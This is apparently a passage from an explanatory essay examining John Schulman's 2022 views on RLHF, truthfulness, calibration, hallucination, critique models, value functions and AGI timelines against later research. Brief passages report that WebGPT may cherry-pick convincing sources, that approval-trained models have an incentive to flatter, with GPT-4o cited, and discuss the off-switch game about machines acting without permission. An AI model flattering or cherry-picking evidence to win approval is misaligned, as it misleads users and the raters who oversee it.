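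A claim can have support and still be false. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking sources that labellers will find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. In a test of 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions that assumed the false belief was true ("Why did the government fake the moon landing?") seemed to draw more inaccurate answers than those with neutral or sceptical wording. The sample was too small to be conclusive, and most answers still rejected the belief. They propose debate as one remedy, in which developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

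Checking support is also slow. Schulman calls it a "frustrating finding" that raters went through a long process for each comparison, perhaps half an hour, and training used only one bit of the result. Nakano and colleagues give an average of about ten minutes, although many of the steps were usually optional for most of the project. At ten minutes each, the 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model took roughly 2,700 hours. Each comparison was recorded as better, worse or equal, so the labels amount to at most about 3 kilobytes. Raters also scored qualities such as coherence and the support for individual claims, but training the reward model to predict some of these scores as well did not significantly improve its accuracy.

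Schulman mentions Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, as a promising alternative. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers split good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice. They showed a participant one rule, asked them to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then asked whether the chatbot had broken it. Schulman remembered a separate reward model for each rule, but Sparrow used a single rule model that took the rule as an input, alongside models of overall preference. Participants got Sparrow to break the rule in 8% of these conversations.

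Rules work best when a violation is visible in the conversation, but false statements often can't be recognized from the conversation alone. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues note that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to judge whether the evidence backed a statement.

### What a model might represent about truth

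InstructGPT had no browser, but its labellers rewarded truthfulness, among other qualities. Chauhan asked how a network could learn to be truthful from examples when it has nothing to check its statements against.

Schulman answers that to continue a text, a pretrained model must infer what kind of person wrote it, so it will continue a post from the Reddit forum WallStreetBets differently from a New York Times article. Fine-tuning can then narrow the model to the best of these styles, where "best" depends on the instructions. Schulman expects the result to be safe and "a bit corporate".

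Schulman thinks truthfulness in a language model is probably more than a style. False information in a prompt affects what text is likely to follow, so learning to predict text well should push a model to track whether statements are true. RL could then train it to produce true statements rather than imitate a truthful-sounding author, though he adds that it would be hard to tell which a model is doing.

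Wrong answers don't refute this, because the training objective itself can encourage them. Nakano and colleagues call such errors "imitative falsehoods", and they include repeating common misconceptions. If many people write that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a good predictor will write it too, as GPT-3 did, whatever else it represents.

InstructGPT's results are encouraging but modest. Ouyang and colleagues report in their introduction that it gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but their results section calls the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks such as summarising, where everything should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also tended to accept false premises. When it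 was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer offered several theories and mentioned the lack of hard scientific evidence.

### Confidence in a token and confidence in a claim

Schulman's most testable claim is about calibration. He says that when a language model gives a next token a probability of 80%, that token is right about 80% of the time, because the training objective penalises any other figure. He concludes that models "definitely have the information" to be calibrated about whole statements, and that getting them to express uncertainty about as well as people do isn't an insurmountable problem.

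The probability a model assigns to the tokens it writes can be very different from the probability that its statement is true. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a paper Schulman cites, includes the task of naming any prime number below 208. A model that could identify all 46 might spread its probability evenly, giving each about 2%. Its answer would then have a low probability even though it was certain to be correct.

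A model with no information about an obscure person's birthday can give each of 365 dates the same probability, which is perfectly calibrated. But if it has to write a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the sentence won't show that the date was a guess.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words or percentages. They gave it about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions with its own answers, each labelled with how often GPT-3 got that type of question right. Then they tested it on other arithmetic. The table gives the mean squared error of the confidence, multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

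| Source of the confidence | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated by the model | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| The same confidence every time | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best measure on questions with several right answers, where token probabilities are misleading. On multiplication and division, it did no better than giving the same confidence every time. Lin and colleagues also found evidence that the model's ability to state its confidence depends on representations from pretraining that correlate with its uncertainty about its answers. That fits Schulman's view, although uncertainty about arithmetic is much narrower than a general sense of what is true.

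The other paper he cites, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), found that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when each option has a letter, so that one token stands for one claim. The researchers also showed models their own answers and asked whether each was true. The models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, could tell right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree, and larger models did it better.

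They then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models trained this way on trivia could still partly predict their success on mathematics and code questions, but the probabilities they gave were poorly calibrated. So the information Schulman describes does seem to exist, but it was hard to extract for unfamiliar kinds of question.

Training on human preferences can distort a model's calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked miscalibrated after RLHF, but that rescaling their probabilities with a single number, the temperature, mostly corrected this on several tests. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RL and less well calibrated afterward.

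### Why models kept guessing

Schulman returned to the subject in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he argued that training a model to imitate human answers can teach it to make things up. Suppose a demonstrator is asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and correctly writes "Solo". If the model has never come across the film, it learns to produce an answer it has no basis for. If the demonstrator writes "I don't know" but the model does have the answer, it learns to withhold information. Demonstrators can't see what the model has stored, so they can't avoid both mistakes.

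Schulman proposed using demonstrations to teach the model how to express doubt and RL to teach it when to do so. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and suggests a high reward for correct answers, a low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors. OpenAI's reward models, trained on comparisons, gave no good signal of how much worse a confident error is. Schulman acknowledged that they measured "what's convincing, what sounds right".

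A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that, in the InstructGPT paper, models trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than those trained with RL. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. Neither point is a good test of Schulman's argument, which is about answering from memory, because the measurements come from tasks where the facts are in the supplied text. A 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues is a closer test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in that experiment, fine-tuning on new information at first reduced made-up answers and later increased them.

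Kalai and colleagues also prove that calibration has a price. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and err the share of a model's output that is false. Now use the model as a lie detector: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test this on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If the detector is wrong at a rate err_det, then

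$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{det}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where δ is the gap between how often the model's own output and the training text fall above the threshold. This gap is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small.

If δ is small, the model must produce below-threshold statements about as often as they occur in the training text. At most |V|/|E| of that output can be valid, and the rest is errors. Every error above the threshold adds at least another 1/|E| to the error rate. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must often state false ones.

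How often a pretrained model gets facts wrong depends on how many facts occur only once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item would be new.

So the calibration that Schulman finds reassuring also guarantees errors in a pretrained model. The two views are compatible, since later training could use the same information to make the model say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say this often doesn't happen because of how developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess could only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold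 t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

The proof is solid, but Kalai and colleagues explain why guessing persists with an argument about incentives, which they did not test by training models under both kinds of grading. The theory also assumes that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything that the source documents can contain. The theory therefore explains invented birthdays much better than widely repeated myths.

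### What to memorise and what to look up

Chauhan also asked how much a language model should know and how much it should look up. Schulman rejected both extremes. He wouldn't try to store all human knowledge in a network's weights, and he thought retrieval would be useful at least for current events. But he found it hard to separate factual knowledge from understanding. An expert who knows many facts can recall them quickly and combine them, and models that absorbed more facts as they grew also got better at reasoning. He had seen no successful tiny model that looked everything up and used its weights only for reasoning.

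WebGPT's results mostly support him. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 58.7% from memory and 69.5% with WebGPT's help. UnitedQA, a specialised retrieval system that used far less computation, scored 68.9%, so trivia doesn't need a giant model. Size mattered more for open-ended questions. Although every WebGPT model could look things up, the larger ones more often gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA.

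The later theory suggests which facts a model should look up. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many documents, but a birthday that appears in a single obituary is worth looking up. A model would also need to recognise when to search. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor is a step towards that, because its estimate of the chance that the model could answer a question rose when they supplied a relevant document. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" still favours an invented answer when the search finds nothing useful.

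Some mistakes have little to do with memory or search. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted one D.

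## What Schulman expected of research and of AI in 2022, and what followed

Citations let OpenAI's raters check answers they couldn't have judged unaided. Schulman expected raters to need more help of this kind as models took on harder work. He told TalkRL that he thought of alignment mostly as "the problem of getting the model to try to do the right thing", as distinct from what the model is capable of. A raw language model may be able to answer a question correctly and still write a wrong answer, because the text so far suggests that someone ignorant is replying. Extra training can make it try to give the correct answer. By this definition, a model that tries to answer correctly and fails is still aligned but lacks the ability.

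### Critiques as help for raters

OpenAI had recently described three stages of alignment work: training models on human feedback, training them to help people evaluate, and training them to do alignment research. Schulman said he had started on the second and that the third was the furthest off. He said that supervising a model at or below human level is fairly simple. For harder questions, he suggested having one model write the answer and another critique it. The rater then only has to check whether the flaws named in the critique are real, which is usually easier than finding them.

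OpenAI had already tested this on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) reported that labellers who could read a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who couldn't. The critiques also exposed errors in summaries that people had written to mislead. But even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques.

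McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. For code with naturally occurring language-model errors, people preferred the critic model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic model also reported nonexistent bugs. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

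A model's critiques can only be as good as the model's judgement. In September 2026 Schulman told Patel that research still gets held up where models have worse judgement than people or can't check themselves well enough.

Another development has made hard tasks easier to train for than the 2022 argument would suggest. Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement) is a Chinese account of that September conversation. In it, Schulman says that training on tasks with checkable answers also improves models on tasks that are harder to check, and that nobody had a reason to expect this beforehand. If the effect is large, people need to judge fewer of the hard answers, though they still need some way to find out whether the training has worked.

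According to Zhang, Schulman now puts specifying goals first in alignment and expects people to keep doing it even if AI does all the technical work. He says post-training teams are large because people have to decide how a model should behave in countless situations. In his 2022 definition of alignment, he took "the right thing" more or less as given.

### Russell's proposal, and whether RLHF carries it out

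Chauhan asked about Stuart Russell, who had sat on Schulman's doctoral committee. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that a powerful machine with a fixed objective is dangerous because it will pursue that objective even when people would want it to stop. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Schulman said he totally agreed. He said he could ask for a little more of something, but wouldn't want a machine to take any request like that to the extreme.

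A simple case, which Russell and his colleagues analysed as the "off-switch game", shows why uncertainty makes a machine cautious. A machine is considering an action worth U to its owner. It can act, do nothing (worth 0), or ask the owner, who will allow the action only if U is positive. Asking is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the machine's beliefs, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

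Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that U = +10 and a 40% chance that U = −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and asking is worth 6. If the machine were certain that U = +10, both would be worth 10, so even a small disadvantage to asking would lead it to act without permission. This assumes that owners know what is good for them. The more often they misjudge it, the less the machine gains by asking.

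Schulman called RLHF a "practical implementation" of getting towards this behaviour. That description is defensible, because developers infer the reward from people's choices instead of writing it down, and they keep revising it. If you count the developers as part of the system, it keeps learning what people want.

The policy trains against a fixed reward model, which outputs one number for each answer. In the example above, a reward model that had learned the average value would give the action a score of 2, and the policy would learn to act. It would learn to ask only if raters had rewarded asking. A reward model's prediction that 73% of raters will prefer an answer can be quite certain, but the model has no output for uncertainty about whether those raters are right. The KL penalty makes the policy more cautious, but its weight is the same whether the reward model's score is reliable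 or a wild guess.

Developers could train several reward models and lower the reward wherever the models' scores differ. That would bring RLHF closer to Russell's proposal, but it wouldn't help with a bias that most raters share, since all the reward models would learn it and give similar scores.

Schulman's later description of RLHF fits the objection better than his 2022 claim does. In a May 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he said RLHF feels "very safe" because the model is only concerned with whether people approve of its text. Russell's machine would treat approval as evidence of what people want, but a model whose goal is approval itself has an incentive to flatter, as GPT-4o did a year later. Schulman limited his reassurance to models that produce a message. He said a model that carries out a long series of actions with tools might have an incentive to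 do "a lot of wacky things" on the way to its final result.

### One answer, one reward

Schulman told TalkRL that RLHF could get by with a simple algorithm partly because it was a contextual bandit problem, with one response and one reward. A longer series of actions, such as a conversation rewarded only at the end, would be harder, and so would interaction with a real system that is hard to simulate. There, he thought, one would probably have to "train a Q function".

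The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Subtracting the value function V(s) gives the advantage. Suppose a customer rates a support chat after 20 replies. A bandit method credits all 20 replies with the same rating. An accurate Q-function would show which reply lowered the rating, and developers could train it using only old conversations.

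WebGPT seems to contradict this. Schulman calls it a contextual bandit, yet he also says that browsing and answering formed "one big RL episode", with many commands before the reward. A note by Eric Jang, who had asked the listener's question about PPO plots, clears up most of the conflict. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, starts from the fact that the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so that

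$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here y is an answer of T tokens to the prompt x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. If the whole answer counts as one action, the policy gradient multiplies this sum by the reward R. If every token counts as an action, it multiplies each term by the rewards still to come. When the only reward arrives at the end and there is no discount, the reward still to come is R at every token, so the two gradients are identical. The same holds for WebGPT's browsing. Bing's replies are part of the episode, but the network's weights don't affect what Bing returns for a given query, so the replies add nothing to the gradient.

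The number of steps still affects how noisy the gradient is. Jang shows that the gradient's variance contains one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens. An answer of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and one of 1,000 tokens has 499,500, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length. Rewards partway through an answer would help, because a token needn't get credit for rewards that came before it. But developers rarely have a good way to score part of an answer, so they score the whole answer.

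Nakano and colleagues had faced a mild form of this problem. After each WebGPT episode, they had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotes, which roughly doubled the amount it learned per episode. They could do this because the quotes can be reused any number of times, whereas Schulman was worried about situations that nobody can replay.

### Longer tasks without a Q-function

The longer tasks arrived, but most developers still don't train a Q-function. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls methods without a learned value function "the practical default" and finds only a limited number of works on the alternatives. Developers instead run several attempts at the same task and compare the results, as in GRPO, which requires an environment they can copy and restart. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the software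 company Cursor needed a lot of infrastructure just to run the environments when it used RL to train a coding model on top of an open model. Code suits this approach because a program can be copied and tested again, unlike a conversation with an actual customer.

Schulman was therefore right about the difficulty but has so far been wrong about the likely remedy. Comparing whole attempts does not solve the credit problem he described, because every step of an attempt gets the same credit or blame. *VICT* (2026) describes methods without a value function as attractive for long agent runs, but says they leave open how to assign credit for the final outcome to individual actions. *Le Critique* (2026) also describes the loss of detailed credit as a drawback of these methods, though they often do better than a poorly fitted value function.

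Value functions for language models are often poorly fitted, and more training may not fix that. A standard one reads a partial answer and outputs a number without any intermediate reasoning. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) points to constructed RL problems in which computing the value is P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. A network with a fixed number of layers probably can't do that in a single pass. This is a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. The paper proposes a value model that generates text before it gives its estimate. *ProAct* (2026) reports that learned value estimates on long tasks are noisy and often make training unstable. It gets steadier estimates from simulations of what happens next that take little compute, but this again requires a simulator.

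Schulman discussed the unpopularity of value functions with Cursor in December 2025. According to daily.dev, he also talked about training generators together with verifiers, an idea close to the critiques of 2022. On TalkRL in 2022, however, he had named TD3, SAC, MuZero and EfficientZero as highlights since PPO, and all four learn value functions. He hesitated to say that they were mostly used for toy tasks and benchmarks, because he was sure that some people were doing real things with them.

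Chauhan also asked whether RL algorithms were needed at all. A decision transformer learns from recorded episodes labelled with their total reward, then continues a prompt that specifies a high reward, so training it is ordinary supervised learning. Schulman found the idea interesting, but it had done worse than RL on the problems he and his colleagues had tried. Results since then support his view. Zhang describes a discussion with two fellow researchers, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, about why RL has worked better than the industry expected a year earlier. Millidge's explanation is that supervised training makes a model match every token of an example, including the irrelevant ones, while RL trains it only on whether the result was right.

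O'Neill adds that RL changes the weights very little, so it preserves a model's general abilities but can't teach it much that is new. Schulman said in 2022 that RLHF needed only small updates because the pretrained models were already so good. He now also sees a drawback, which is that models keep reusing the same story themes and character names after RL.

He had a similarly deflationary view of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. In 2016 he co-wrote RL², in which a network's memory carried over from one attempt at a task to the next, so the network could improve without changing its weights. By 2022 he thought meta-learning was just learning over a long context and probably needed no special algorithms. Transformers do learn from their context, but long contexts haven't replaced training. O'Neill still lists continual learning and the use of very long contexts among the models' systematic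 weaknesses.

### "Five years or so"

Schulman did not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment. He told Chauhan that people would declare several models to be AGI, then realise after using them for a while that they weren't quite there. He considered RL an "almost essential" part of reaching AGI because it can optimise any objective that depends on an agent's behaviour.

Ethan Caballero of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, then asked for his median estimate of when AGI would arrive. Schulman said "not too far away". Instead of dating AGI, he predicted that AI would be better than people at most current jobs in "five years or so", or about October 2027. He also expected a gradual process over 10 or 15 years, with people staying in control of some work. The forecast is about what AI can do, so slow adoption by employers wouldn't refute it. But it isn't limited to office work, and he didn't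 say how likely he thought it was.

In May 2024, Patel asked Schulman what OpenAI would do if AGI arrived the following year. Schulman didn't think it would, but said "it could be two or three years instead", which was a possibility rather than a median estimate. He was more definite about the near term, and expected models to carry out whole coding projects within a year or two. He guessed that they might still lack experts' taste and ability to deal with ambiguity.

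In September 2026 he described to Patel the cycle he had predicted four years earlier. A new model comes out, people say "This is AGI", and after a month or so it starts to feel dumb. He couldn't say how many more times this would happen. He said models could by then write far more code than a person, but that this didn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

According to Zhang, Schulman also gave new dates. He expected a usable AI remote worker in roughly a year, better at some things than others, and a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity in two. He gave three to four years for AI to beat top human experts at all computer-based mental work. That target is much harder than beating ordinary workers at most jobs, though it leaves out physical work, so the later date doesn't mean he has given up the earlier forecast.

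Other forecasters have used different targets. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel when he expects AI that "beats all humans on the job". *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the economist and AI forecaster Ege Erdil gave a median forecast for full automation.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schulman, 2022 | Better than people at most jobs | about 2027 |
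| Schulman, 2026 | Better than top experts at all computer-based mental work | 2029–2030 |
| Millidge, 2026 | Same | about 2031 |
| O'Neill, 2026 | Same | 2031–2036 |
| Greenblatt | Better than all humans on the job | about 2033 |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Nobody else in the table forecast the same milestone that Schulman did in 2022. A milestone that covers *all* work of some kind is reached only when AI passes people in the last job, and it could pass them in most jobs years earlier. But different definitions don't explain the whole spread. Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill also answered one question in common, and their dates run from 2029 to 2036. In a debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave more than 50%.

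The remote worker comes closer to the 2022 forecast. Zhang describes it as AI that can carry out a complex, month-long project and work with other people. Schulman's date for it falls near the end of his five-year forecast, but an AI with such uneven abilities might still do worse than people at many jobs. O'Neill also expected it in about a year, or two if the AI has to work through a browser. Millidge said three years, because real jobs contain many scattered, unusual tasks.

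Physical work is a bigger obstacle to Schulman's 2027 forecast. Erdil predicts that robots will do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed that year. If he is right, AI won't be better than people at nursing, plumbing or building work by October 2027, and the forecast could come true only for jobs done at a computer.
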